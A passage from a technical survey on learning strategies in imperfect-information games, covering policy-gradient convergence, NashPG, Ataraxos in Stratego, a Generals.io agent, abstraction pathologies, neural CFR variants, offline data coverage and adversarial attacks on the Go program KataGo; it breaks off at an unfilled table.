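*A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) gave the first such guarantee for a policy-gradient method in these games. The guarantee is only for best-iterate convergence, and the equilibrium is a regularised one, like the biased resting points above.

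In August 2026, Kubicek and colleagues wrote that the convergence guarantees had recently been shown to hold for behavioural strategies too, citing Kalogiannis and Farina (2025). *Policy Gradient Methods Converge Globally in Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games* proves that the regularised payoff satisfies a version of the *Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition*. Under the basic form of this condition, the squared size of the gradient is at least a fixed multiple of the shortfall from the best achievable value, so the gradient cannot be zero at a suboptimal policy.

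From this, Kalogiannis and Farina show that several policy-gradient methods reach an approximate Nash equilibrium. The number of updates and sampled games they need is polynomial in the size of the game and in 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error. The result covers only alternating methods, in which the players take turns updating, so it is narrower than Kubicek and colleagues' summary may suggest. Kalogiannis and Farina call the work preliminary. Deep networks add a complication because training adjusts weights that many information states share.

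### NashPG

NashPG is Yu and colleagues' practical version of the moving magnet. It uses PPO, the standard policy-gradient algorithm, which limits each update by ignoring further gains once an action's probability has changed by more than a set ratio. NashPG adds a KL penalty for moving away from the magnet and periodically replaces the magnet with the current policy. In most of the experiments, it replaced the magnet every 10,000 updates, 25 times in all. The code differs from ordinary PPO self-play by about 20 lines.

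NashPG has no convergence proof. It stops after a fixed number of updates instead of waiting for the policy to settle, and it penalises action probabilities instead of mixed strategies. It also weights the penalty at each information state by how often the current players visit that state, a weighting that Yu and colleagues acknowledge is a heuristic.

NashPG matched or beat magnetic mirror descent, R-NaD, NFSP and PSRO on exploitability in four games where it can be computed exactly. In three larger games, NashPG had a positive average payoff against every other method, but its leads over magnetic mirror descent in Liar's Dice and Battleship were within one standard deviation of zero. Its lead in no-limit hold'em was clearer, at 0.111 with a standard deviation of 0.023.

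Yu and colleagues also replaced R-NaD's update rule with PPO while keeping its modified rewards and moving magnet. This sometimes hurt performance in the smallest games but helped considerably in the larger ones, where R-NaD with PPO nearly matched NashPG. R-NaD's weakness in the larger games therefore seems to lie mainly in its update rule.

### A comparison with exact exploitability

The penalties in magnetic mirror descent have counterparts in ordinary policy-gradient methods. PPO limits the size of its updates and usually includes an *entropy bonus*, which rewards unpredictable policies. At a single decision, maximising entropy is the same as minimising the KL divergence from a uniform magnet. Rudolph and colleagues therefore suspected that standard methods had a poor reputation in these games because researchers had tuned them badly, in particular by setting the entropy bonus too low.

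To test this, they wrote programs that compute exact exploitability in five games with millions of information states. In Liar's Dice, players bid on the total number of matching dice. In this version, each player rolls two five-sided dice. Phantom tic-tac-toe and Dark Hex are board games played on nine cells in which players cannot see each other's moves. A player who tries to use an occupied cell must choose another one in the standard versions, but loses the turn in the "abrupt" versions.

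| Game | Information states | Value to player 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 15.7 million | 0.018 |
| Dark Hex | 6.1 million | 1.000 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 27.3 million | 0.384 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 6.0 million | 0.667 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 23.3 million | 0.550 |

Rudolph and colleagues argue that much smaller games, such as Leduc poker, test a different skill, because an agent visits the same few states repeatedly and can learn precise probabilities for each. In a large game, it has to play well at states it has never visited.

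They compared seven algorithms. PPO, PPG (a variant of PPO) and magnetic mirror descent represented generic policy-gradient methods. The others were R-NaD, NFSP, PSRO and ESCHER, a neural method based on CFR. For each algorithm and game, they tried 50 settings with three random seeds each, then ran the best five settings again with ten new seeds. The 7,000 training runs lasted 10 million steps each and took more than 345,000 processor hours in total.

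None of the four specialised algorithms outperformed the three generic methods, which performed about equally well. NFSP and R-NaD matched them or came close in a few cases. PSRO did poorly except in Dark Hex, where some runs found an exact equilibrium and others with the same settings did not. ESCHER was not competitive in any game. Direct matches between the trained policies gave a similar ranking.

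These results are strong evidence that generic policy gradients should not be dismissed, but they do not establish a general ranking. Rudolph and colleagues point out that they tested only five games, four of them similar, and only one variant each of the methods based on fictitious play, double oracle and CFR. Other settings might have helped the weaker algorithms, and preliminary runs suggested that all seven would keep improving after 10 million steps. The researchers expected the generic methods to win, so they acknowledge that readers should scrutinise their tuning. They published the settings and results of every run.

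### How Ataraxos was trained

The Stratego agent Ataraxos shows that regularised self-play can work in a much larger game. Sokota and colleagues trained its setup and move networks together from scratch. The setup network received an entropy bonus, and the move network was pulled towards a magnet policy that picks a random movable piece and then a random legal move for it.

Sokota and colleagues gradually lowered both penalties during training, along with the move network's learning rate. They describe the regularisation as somewhat like an energy reserve. The agent remained weak when they lowered the regularisation too slowly. If they lowered it too quickly, the agent improved rapidly at first, but then its entropy collapsed, and it had little capacity to keep learning and was often easy to exploit.

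Training took one week on 16 H100s, Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors, and used 163 million games. The belief network for search took another four days on four H100s. Sokota and colleagues estimate the total cost at less than $8,000, compared with $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash, which used about 5.5 billion games.

In 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. It won 15, lost one and drew four. Niemeijer had time to prepare between games, received a bonus for each win or draw, and knew that the agent would not adapt to him. These conditions made the match a better test for weaknesses than a series of one-off games. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship.

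Ataraxos used search in the match against Niemeijer, so the result does not measure training alone. Sokota and colleagues tested the trained policy without search in Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces per player. Over 50 games each, it beat the players ranked fourth (29 wins, 17 losses), third (36 wins, 12 losses) and first (26 wins, 21 losses) in the world, with the remaining games drawn. The top-ranked player was again Niemeijer, and the agent beat him 31 to 14 in a second series when it used search.

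### An agent for Generals.io

Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) used an even simpler method in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. Generals.io is an online strategy game in which two players expand their armies across a grid and try to capture each other's base. They move at the same time and can see only the cells next to their own territory.

The agent trained with PPO and an entropy bonus, always playing against its own current policy. Its reward depended only on whether it won or lost. Since an untrained policy rarely finds the opponent's base, training began with the bases two to six cells apart and gradually increased the distance. Straka and colleagues left out the extra penalty that would have turned the method into magnetic mirror descent, and training remained stable. They also tried several hand-written policies as magnets, but these worked no better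 than the entropy bonus.

After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent played on the game's public ladder for two months. It came first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of its 1,147 rated games, or 82.5%. As of September 20, 2026, its records against the two highest-rated human players were 189–67 and 32–18. It also won all 13 rated games against the strongest program that does not use learning. As with Ataraxos, its exploitability is unknown.

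Straka and colleagues also tried three combinations of annealing schedules for the learning rate and entropy bonus, and the resulting agents were about equally strong. They suspect the range over which the values decrease matters more than the shape of the curve, but they ran each combination only once.

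## What does function approximation do to the learned strategy?

The convergence proofs for CFR and fictitious play assume a table with a separate entry for every information state. A neural network only approximates such a table, so its estimates of values and regrets contain errors, and training at one information state can change the policy at others. A larger network reduces some of the resulting errors, but not those that come from the training method or the game itself.

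### Small value errors and large policy changes

In the modified matching pennies game described earlier, a small change in the estimate of player 2's strategy can make a greedy player switch from tails to heads. If player 1 estimates that player 2 shows heads with probability 0.65, tails is better (0.70 against 0.65). If the estimate is 0.68, heads is better (0.68 against 0.64).

In chess, a program that picks the worse of two nearly equal moves loses only about the difference between their values. Here, choosing the wrong side of the coin also loses only 0.04 or 0.05 against the estimated opponent, but an opponent who adapts can raise the loss to 2/3. More accurate estimates do not help a greedy player, because when two actions earn the same at equilibrium, even a tiny error determines which one the player chooses.

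A regularised policy responds more smoothly to value errors. In the previous section, magnetic mirror descent with a uniform magnet settled where the logit for heads was d/α, the estimated advantage of heads divided by the temperature. An error of 0.05 in d therefore moves the logit by 0.05/α. If player 2's policy stays fixed, this raises player 1's frequency of heads by about one percentage point when α = 1. The frequency rises from 64% to 75% when α = 0.1, and from 66% to over 99% when α = 0.01. Lowering the temperature removes bias but makes the policy more sensitive to value errors.

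A constant error does less damage if both players keep adapting. Suppose player 1 always overestimates heads by 0.05, and training converges at a temperature close to zero. Player 1 is then indifferent when

y + 0.05 = 2(1 − y), so y = 0.65

where y is player 2's probability of heads. Player 2's own estimates are accurate, so player 1 still shows heads two times in three. Player 1's error has made player 2 exploitable, but only by 0.70 − 0.67 = 0.03.

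### Information states that share weights

A network may give two information states similar outputs even though they need different policies. In the Kuhn poker equilibrium, player 2 answers a bet by folding the jack and calling with the queen one time in three. Suppose player 2's network must call equally often with both cards. If the rest of the strategy stays the same, the least exploitable choice is to call one time in three with each. Player 2 then sometimes calls with a jack, which cannot win, and player 1's best average result rises from −1/18 to 0.

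A larger network or more training can fix this only if the input distinguishes the two cards. Larger networks are also slower. Sokota and colleagues report substantial trade-offs between how efficiently Ataraxos's move network learned from its games and how fast each training iteration ran, and they chose the network's size to balance the two.

Shared weights also limit how large an update can safely be. Ataraxos can make larger updates during search than during training, partly because its search does not change the weights.

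### When more detail makes a strategy worse

Before neural networks, poker programmers usually grouped similar information states, solved the resulting smaller game and used the solution in the full one. This is called *abstraction*. It imposes the same restriction as a network that cannot separate two states, but researchers can control the groups exactly. Programmers generally assumed that a finer abstraction would give a less exploitable strategy.

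Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009), in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, tested this assumption in Leduc poker, which has two jacks, two queens and two kings. They varied which private cards each player could distinguish, solved the resulting game and measured player 1's exploitability in the full game. With any abstraction, a player learned only whether the shared card matched their own. The results are in thousandths of a small bet per hand:

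| Player 1 distinguishes | Player 2 distinguishes | Player 1's exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| King from the other two | King from the other two | 272 |
| King from the other two | All three ranks | 274 |
| All three ranks | All three ranks | 360 |
| Everything | All three ranks | 491 |
| King from the other two | Everything | 69 |
| All three ranks | Everything | 55 |

Letting both players distinguish the jack from the queen raised player 1's exploitability from 272 to 360. Restoring the full game for player 1 alone raised it to 491. In a no-limit version of the game, adding a bet size also raised player 1's exploitability, from 238 when the players could only bet all their chips to 373 when they could also bet the size of the pot. With four bet sizes, it was 94.

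Waugh and colleagues explain the effect with a small game. The numbers are player 2's payments to player 1:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Player 1 plays B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

Let p be the probability that player 1 plays B. In the full game, player 1 does best with p = 8/9, which guarantees about 5.33. If an abstraction leaves player 2 with only a and b, any p from 5/8 to 1 is optimal in the abstract game, including 8/9. Even the worst of these strategies guarantees 3.75 in the full game.

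Suppose the abstraction also includes c. Player 1's only optimal strategy becomes p = 6/11, and in the full game player 2 can reply with d and hold player 1 to about 3.27. Option c makes B look less attractive, but the abstraction still lacks d, the option that makes playing A too often dangerous.

Extra options for player 1 can be just as harmful. If player 1 can only play B and player 2 can only play c, the solution is B, which guarantees 5 in the full game. If player 1 can also play A, the solution becomes A because it earns 8 against c, but A earns nothing if player 2 plays d in the full game.

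Part of the problem is that an abstract game can have many equilibria, and a solver may return a poor one. Waugh and colleagues also computed the least exploitable equilibrium of each abstraction. When both players could distinguish all three ranks, using this equilibrium lowered player 1's exploitability only from 360 to 358, so the coarser abstraction was still better. When player 1 had full information and player 2 could not distinguish the queen from the king, player 1's exploitability fell more, from 346 to 233. But it was lower still, at 219, in a game where player 2 had full information and player 1 did not know its own card until the shared card appeared.

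If player 2 has no restrictions, a finer abstraction for player 1 never makes player 1's worst case worse. Solving the game then finds the strategy with the best worst case among those player 1 can represent, and a finer abstraction only adds strategies to that set.

Waugh and colleagues solved their games exactly, without neural networks, so their results apply to neural self-play only by analogy. But the same mechanism could arise there. If both players use the same network and that network cannot represent some counter-strategy, training will not penalise policies vulnerable to it.

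### Overfitting to an abstraction

For a long time, nobody could check for these problems in a full-sized poker game. *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, 2016) describes a faster way to compute best responses, which made the check possible for limit Texas hold'em. The computation takes 76 days on one processor, or just over a day on 72.

Larger abstractions gave less exploitable strategies for each of four methods of grouping hands, a more encouraging result than those from Leduc poker. In two cases, the larger abstraction only split existing groups, as in Waugh and colleagues' tests, and exploitability still fell slightly. This suggests that the pathologies are uncommon with these methods, although they could still occur.

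However, training for longer within one abstraction could make the strategy worse. In both abstractions that Johanson tested, exploitability in the full game dropped quickly at first and then slowly increased, while exploitability in the abstract game kept falling. Johanson calls this a form of overfitting.

Solving a slightly wrong game could even make the strategy less exploitable. In one abstraction, adding a 4% bonus to the winner's payoff lowered the equilibrium strategy's exploitability from 267 to 261 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Johanson suggests that this distortion may have masked some of the abstraction's errors.

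Matches between programs would not have revealed these differences. In the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, a program with an exploitability of 135 lost to one with 300 by 3 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a margin of error of 2.

Johanson and his colleagues based a remedy, *CFR-BR*, on the safe case from Waugh and colleagues' work. The player in training uses CFR within an abstraction, while its opponent plays a best response from the full game on every pass. An opponent who always plays a best response never has positive regret, so the regret argument from the previous section still applies. The trained player's average strategy approaches the least exploitable one that the abstraction can represent.

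Calculating a full best response on every pass would be too slow, so CFR-BR uses sampling. In an abstraction with 5.8 billion information states, it reduced exploitability to 63 for the average strategy and 41 for the latest one. The second figure was the lowest reported for limit hold'em at the time. In 2015, the same research group solved the game with a three-month computation.

### Approximate regrets and averages

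Neural versions of CFR have to approximate two tables, one for the regrets and one for the average strategy. *Deep CFR*, which Noam Brown and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses networks for both:

1. The algorithm plays through sampled parts of the game. It tries all of one player's actions and samples the opponent's actions and the chance events.
2. It records the regrets and trains a network to predict them at every information state.
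3. Regret matching turns the predictions into the next policy.
4. A second network learns the average of all the policies from their recorded action probabilities.

An error in the first network changes the policy directly. In the earlier CFR example from Kuhn poker, player 1's regrets with the jack after two passes were 3/24 for betting and 5/24 for checking, so the next policy bet with probability 3/8. If the network overestimated the regret for betting by 1/24, that probability would rise to 4/9.

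In the theoretical bound on Deep CFR's regret, one part shrinks as the number of passes grows, as in ordinary CFR. Another part remains however long the algorithm runs. It grows with the number of information states and with the square root of the network's excess prediction error, which is how much worse its predictions are than the best possible fit to the data. A larger network can reduce this part by fitting the regrets better, but only if there is enough data to train it.

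*Single Deep CFR*, which Eric Steinberger introduced in 2019, removes the second network and its error. It stores the regret network from every pass, draws one before each game and follows the corresponding policy to the end. This is the kind of policy mixture described earlier, so it gives the correct reach-weighted average without computing it. The drawback is that the agent has to keep all the networks.

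Both methods need a simulator that can return to an earlier position and try another action. *DREAM*, which Steinberger and colleagues introduced in 2020, learns from single games played from start to finish. It has to correct for the actions it did not try, and does so with *importance sampling*, which divides each result by the probability of sampling it.

This correction is right on average but can be very noisy. Suppose a sequence of ten actions always earns 1, and the learner samples each action with probability 1/2. The learner completes the sequence on average once in 1,024 games. Its estimate of the payoff is 1,024 in that game and 0 in the others, which gives the correct mean of 1 but a variance of 1,023.

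DREAM reduces the noise by subtracting a learned prediction, called a *baseline*, and applying the correction only to the difference. If the baseline in the example is 0.9, the estimate is 0.9 in most games and 0.9 + 0.1 × 1,024 = 103.3 in the rare one. The average is still 1, but the variance falls to about 10. A better baseline would reduce the variance further, but a larger regret network would not, because the noise is in the data. Rudolph and colleagues note that the variance is worst in games with many steps and makes the regrets hard for a network to learn.

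*ESCHER*, which Stephen McAleer and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids importance sampling by estimating regrets with a learned value function and choosing the updating player's actions from a fixed sampling policy. The opponent's changing policy still affects how often an information state comes up, as CFR's weights require, but the updating player's effect on that frequency stays the same throughout training. It multiplies all the regrets at the state by a constant, which doesn't change the result of regret matching.

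Rudolph and colleagues point out that ESCHER needs a uniform sampling policy, which makes it hard to collect enough data from relevant lines of play. With five actions at each of ten decisions, a given sequence comes up about once in 9.8 million games. This may help explain ESCHER's weak results in their benchmark.

### Actions the policy has nearly abandoned

Softmax policies have a separate problem that would occur even with perfect value estimates. For a single decision, the gradient of the expected payoff with respect to the logit z(a) is

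π(a) [q(a) − v]

where v is the policy's average payoff, Σ_b π(b) q(b). The factor π(a) makes the gradient tiny for an action the policy rarely plays, however good the action has become. This matters in self-play because the opponent keeps changing, and an action that was bad earlier in training may be needed later.

*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (NeuRD), which Daniel Hennes and colleagues introduced in 2019, removes this factor and changes each logit in proportion to q(a) − v. At a single decision, this is the update used in the previous section to show naive self-play cycling. The times below are how long it takes to raise the better of two actions to 50% probability when their values differ by 1. One unit of time is the number of small steps over which the learning rates add up to 1.

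| Starting probability of the better action | Ordinary softmax gradient | NeuRD |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| 1% | 54 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 506 | 6.9 |

However, NeuRD needs accurate values for actions the agent rarely takes. If it estimates them from sampled games, it has to either rely on a value network trained on little relevant data or divide by small probabilities, which brings back the variance of importance sampling. NeuRD also does not stop the players from cycling through strategies, so it still needs averaging or regularisation.

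DeepNash combined NeuRD with R-NaD's regularisation. Yu and colleagues found that replacing R-NaD's update rule with PPO helped considerably in larger games. PPO's gradient includes the factor that NeuRD removes, so the factor does not seem to be the main obstacle in those games. But the comparison does not isolate the factor's effect, because PPO also limits its updates differently. An entropy bonus or a uniform magnet also offers some protection by keeping probabilities from becoming tiny.

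### Values without a unique target

Search programs such as DeepStack and ReBeL use a network to estimate how much each possible hand is worth at equilibrium. These hand values may not be unique, even though the value of the whole game is.

Kuhn poker has this problem at the deal. Player 1 can choose any a from 0 to 1/3 in equilibrium, and player 2's average result with each card depends on that choice:

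| Player 2's card | Average result | With a = 0 | With a = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Queen | −a | 0 | −1/3 |
| King | 7/6 + a | 7/6 | 3/2 |

The three results always average 1/18, the value of the game to player 2. But a network that learns the value of the queen from several solutions may get targets anywhere between −1/3 and 0. A larger network cannot fix this, because all the targets are correct.

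Kovařík, Seitz and colleagues point out in *Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2019) that approximation is probably easier with a single target. When there are several, it helps if any average of valid value functions is also valid, since a network trained on conflicting targets tends to learn their average. In the Kuhn example, averaging the last two columns gives the correct values for a = 1/6, but taking the queen's value from one column and the king's from the other gives incorrect values. For example, with 0 for the queen and 3/2 for the king, the game would appear to be worth 1/6 to player 2, three times its true value.

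Kovařík and colleagues proved that averages remain valid for certain types of value function and left the general question open. They remained optimistic because the lack of a unique target caused no difficulty in their experiments. In three games, they used a simple network to estimate values at the edge of a limited search. The search produced strategies with low exploitability when the network was close to optimal, but not otherwise. Which error measure they used to train the network made surprisingly little difference.

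### Averaging the weights

One inexpensive remedy for training noise is to average the network's weights. After each training iteration, the program updates a second copy of the weights:

new average = τ × old average + (1 − τ) × current weights

This is an *exponential moving average*. With τ = 0.999, it covers roughly the last thousand iterations. Training continues with the current weights, but the agent plays with the averaged ones.

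Averaging a network's weights gives a different strategy from the average strategy in CFR or fictitious play. Suppose a policy shows heads 1% of the time with one set of weights and 50% with another. Averaging the two policies gives 25.5%, but if the weights are simply the logits, averaging them gives 9%. Weight averaging also doesn't account for reach probabilities, so the convergence guarantee for average strategies doesn't apply to it.

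Straka and colleagues compared the averaged and current weights in three large training runs for their Generals.io agent, playing 500 games between the two versions every 1,000 iterations, up to iteration 39,000. The averaged weights were worse for the first few thousand iterations because they included much of the weak early policy. From iteration 4,000, the averaged weights were ahead at every checkpoint in all three runs, by 65 Elo points on average, which corresponds to a score of about 59%. The lead shrank during training but was still 32 points at the end, or a score of about 55%.

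Straka and colleagues suggest that averaging smooths out abrupt changes from single iterations and preserves responses to opponents that the latest policy no longer faces in self-play. They did not test these explanations separately.

The evidence from Ataraxos is similar but weaker. Sokota and colleagues tested averaged and current weights against a fixed opponent, using training runs with three random seeds. The averaged weights had equal or better mean performance, and their results varied less between seeds. Both comparisons measured playing strength, so they do not show whether averaging the weights makes a policy less exploitable.

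## What does a finite training distribution leave untrained?

Self-play trains a policy mainly on the situations that come up when it plays itself, but a real opponent can steer the game into other situations. An information state is *off-path* if the trained policies rarely or never reach it when playing each other. A policy's behavior there depends largely on what it learned at other states or on how training began. Better estimates at the visited states do not fix this, because training provides little or no data from the off-path states.

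### An untrained reply in Kuhn poker

In the Kuhn poker equilibrium with a = 0, player 1 never opens with a bet. Once both players have settled on this equilibrium, player 2 gets no more practice responding to an opening bet.

Suppose player 2 ends up folding the queen to every bet but otherwise plays its equilibrium strategy. Against the player 1 it trained with, it does as well as before. But a different player 1 can bet the jack. By the earlier formula, this bluff averages −1/2, compared with −1 for checking. Player 1 holds the jack in a third of the deals, so its average result rises by 1/6, from −1/18 to 1/9 of a chip per hand.

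Calling too often is also a mistake:

| Player 2's queen, facing a bet | Player 1's best response | Player 1's average result |
|---|---|---|
| Never calls | Bet every jack | 1/9 |
| Calls one time in three | Nothing beats the equilibrium | −1/18 |
| Always calls | Bet every king | 1/18 |

If player 2 calls with probability c, player 1 can gain (1 − 3c)/6 by betting the jack when c is below 1/3, and (3c − 1)/18 by betting the king when c is above 1/3. To prevent both gains, player 2 must call with probability exactly 1/3 at a state that equilibrium play never reaches.

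Other off-path states are harmless. In the equilibrium with a = 1/3, player 1 always bets the king, so it never faces a bet after checking a king. Even if its policy would fold there, no opponent could profit, because the state arises only if player 1 checks the king. An untrained state can make a policy exploitable only if an opponent can reach it while the player follows that policy.

In a long game, such gaps can remain even after extensive training. If a line of play requires three moves that the trained policy makes one time in a thousand each, self-play will follow it about once in a billion games. Ataraxos trained on 163 million games, but an adversary who knows about the line can play it every time.

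### What a fixed dataset must contain

The theory is clearest for *offline learning*, in which an algorithm receives a fixed set of recorded games and cannot play any more. With only one player, records that cover an optimal strategy are enough. *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) showed that two-player zero-sum games need broader coverage.

Their proof uses two small games that differ in a single payoff. The numbers are player 2's payments to player 1:

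| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays X | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Player 1 plays Y | 0 or 1 | 0.75 |

Suppose the records cover every combination except Y against A, whose payoff is either 0 or 1. If it is 0, the equilibrium is X against A, and the game is worth 0.25. If it is 1, the equilibrium is Y against B, and the game is worth 0.75. The records include the equilibrium in either case, but they look the same in both. Cui and Du prove that any algorithm's answer has a NashConv of at least 0.25 in one of the two games, however many records the algorithm has.

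Their condition for success is *unilateral coverage*. For some equilibrium (x\*, y\*), the records must cover x\* against every strategy of player 2, and y\* against every strategy of player 1. The records can omit combinations in which both players depart from the equilibrium. Both versions of the example fail the condition because each lacks one required combination.

Unilateral coverage is sufficient if the algorithm is pessimistic, meaning that it assumes a bad outcome for the player wherever data are scarce. The records cover every reply to the equilibrium strategy, so the algorithm can accurately estimate what that strategy guarantees. Apart from sampling error, it can underestimate what other strategies guarantee but not overestimate it. By picking the strategy with the highest estimated guarantee, the algorithm therefore gets roughly the value of the game or better. In the example,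 a pessimistic player 1 would assume that the missing payoff is 0 and choose X. This secures 0.25 in either game but gives up 0.5 if the missing payoff is 1.

Cui and Du assume that both players see the full state of the game, but we can apply the same idea to Kuhn poker. If both players follow the equilibrium with a = 0, only 10 of the 30 possible hands occur. Unilateral coverage requires 24, leaving out the six that happen only if both players depart from the equilibrium, such as player 1 betting the jack and player 2 folding the king. A dataset from self-play at this equilibrium therefore lacks 14 of the 24 required hands.

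The amount of data needed also depends on how rare the relevant situations are. Cui and Du measure this with a number C\*, the largest ratio between how often a one-sided departure would produce a situation and how often the dataset contains it. If a player can always force a situation that makes up a thousandth of the data, C\* is at least 1,000. Up to logarithmic factors, the NashConv of their algorithm's answer is at most of the order of

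√(C\* S A B H³ / n)

where n is the number of recorded games, S the number of states, A and B the numbers of actions and H the number of moves. If C\* is ten times as large, the algorithm needs about ten times as many games for the same bound.

*Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (2023) points out that unilateral coverage is necessary only in the worst case. In some games, the data need only cover the equilibrium and one well-chosen response to it. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) argues that the unilateral coverage condition is circular, because we have to know the equilibrium to check whether the data are good enough to find it. Its own condition refers to a known reference policy instead.

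Liu, Chen and colleagues extended the theory to hidden information in *Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games under Unilateral Coverage* (October 2026). In their games, the players choose once, at the same time, and each has a private type, such as how much a bidder values an item. They construct games with K types per player in which the coverage number is 4K when the types are hidden and 4K² when both players can see them, or 40 and 400 with ten types. With other datasets, the coverage number can be larger when the types are hidden. Hiding information changes which strategies are in equilibrium, and therefore which situations the data must cover.

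Liu and colleagues also assume that the records show both players' private types. A poker site's internal logs would show both, but a player's own records usually would not, because folded cards stay hidden.

In large games, nobody can meet these conditions in full. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it infeasible for a dataset to cover any policy along with every deviation from it by a single player. Its method, based on PSRO, searches among strategies that seem hard to exploit and prefers those whose low exploitability is more certain given the data.

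Imitating the recorded players does not avoid the problem. *Offline Equilibrium Finding* (2022) proves that imitation recovers an equilibrium if the data come from equilibrium players, but gives a uniform policy if they come from random players. Even data from equilibrium players can leave gaps. In Kuhn poker, player 1 never opens with a bet when a = 0, so the records contain no replies to an opening bet to imitate.

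### Making self-play more varied

An agent that trains in a simulator can collect the missing data itself, and the simplest way is to make its play more random. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program from 2017, did this. Before searching for a move in self-play, the program mixed random numbers η(a) into its network's move probabilities p(a):

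P(a) = (1 − ε) p(a) + ε η(a)

The noise lets the search consider any legal move, including those the network would otherwise ignore. But it only changes where the search begins, and the search may still reject those moves.

An entropy bonus keeps unlikely actions in use throughout the game. In Kuhn poker, it also helps to choose among the equilibria. As the bonus shrinks towards zero, the regularised solution approaches an equilibrium in which player 1 bets a jack with probability strictly between 0 and 1/3, and a king three times as often. Player 2 therefore keeps practising its reply against the right mixture of hands.

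This works because the extra bets don't lower player 1's expected payoff in equilibrium. But if a move is a mistake against correct play, its probability falls towards zero as the bonus shrinks. The agent then gets less and less training in punishing the mistake, and may eventually lose the ability to do so.

#### Why uniform play can teach the wrong reply

Another option is to generate training games with a policy that chooses every action equally often. Rudolph and colleagues object that uniform play rarely follows the relevant lines of play in long games. *Offline Fictitious Self-Play for Competitive Games* adds that even a random policy may miss some combinations of states and actions.

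Hidden information creates a further problem that even unlimited data would not fix. Suppose player 2 learns to answer bets in Kuhn poker from games against a player 1 that bets half the time with every card. When player 2 holds the queen, a bet is equally likely to come from a jack or a king. Calling breaks even on average and folding loses one chip, so player 2 learns to call every time. The table above shows that a player 1 that always bets with a king can then win 1/18 of a chip per hand.

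Player 2 has visited the state often enough to learn the best response to the training data, but the hidden cards appeared in that data with the wrong probabilities. In Go, by contrast, the best move in a position does not depend on how often the opponent would have reached it, so the agent only has to see the position in training and learn the right move.

#### Random setups in Stratego

An experiment with Ataraxos suggests that the same thing happens in a much larger game. Sokota and colleagues switched off the learning of setups and drew each player's arrangement of pieces at random, with every possible arrangement equally likely. Ataraxos nevertheless improved much less as training went on.

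They give two reasons. Random setups are weak, which directly makes the agent worse. Training on random setups also gives the move network bad assumptions about the opponent's hidden pieces. For example, a sensible opponent might usually protect the Flag with Bombs, but random setups give the network little basis for predicting this.

Sokota and colleagues ran this version only once, on a smaller training system, and did not retune the other settings. The experiment also does not separate the two reasons. It is good evidence against replacing learned setups with uniform ones, but does not rule out adding a small share of unusual setups to the learned ones.

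The belief network has a similar weakness because it learns only from self-play, and humans may use setups and moves that self-play almost never produces. Sokota and colleagues therefore trained it with *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it relies less on any one pattern. They hoped this would help it generalise to positions that very different opponents, such as humans, can reach. Their ablations don't isolate the effect of dropout. Dropout also adds no games against unfamiliar opponents, so the network still has to extrapolate from self-play.

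### Attacks on Go programs

A more direct approach is to train a second agent, an *exploiter*, to find the gaps. The best-known experiments of this kind use Go, in which players take turns placing stones and capture groups by surrounding them. Both players see the whole board, so an optimal strategy need not randomise or estimate anything hidden. A failure in Go therefore shows how missing experience can weaken an agent even when the game requires neither.

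Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Their method, *victim-play*, works as follows:

1. The exploiter starts with a randomly initialised network and plays against a frozen copy of KataGo.
2. When the exploiter searches ahead, it uses KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's moves.
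3. Training uses only the exploiter's turns, so that it learns to beat KataGo instead of imitating it.
4. When the exploiter wins often enough, it moves on to a later version of KataGo or one that searches more.

The first exploiter got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the exploiter was ahead under the scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule to stop KataGo from passing in such positions and repeated the attack.

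The second exploiter used a different weakness. It lured KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. This *cyclic attack* won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search. It also won 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 *visits* (steps of search) per move, well beyond the level needed to beat the best humans. With ten million visits, an unpatched KataGo still lost 72% of its games.

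Human amateurs could beat the exploiter. But it also beat other superhuman programs that it had never trained against, and human experts learned to carry out the attack themselves. KataGo's training made it a very strong player but did not teach it to recognise when a ring of its own stones was in danger.

#### Three attempts at a defence

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first, which KataGo's developer had already introduced, was to start some self-play games from positions typical of the attack. Such games made up 0.08% of self-play games from December 2022 and later a few tenths of a percent. The resulting networks defended well against the original exploiter.

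The second defence consisted of nine rounds of training an exploiter and then training KataGo against it. In each round, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the latest exploiter and the rest were self-play. By the end, KataGo could beat the exploiters from all the earlier rounds.

The third replaced KataGo's *convolutional* network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule might fail for large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly.

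They then trained new exploiters against each defended program:

| Program under attack | Type of attack | Visits per move | Games the exploiter won |
|---|---|---|---|
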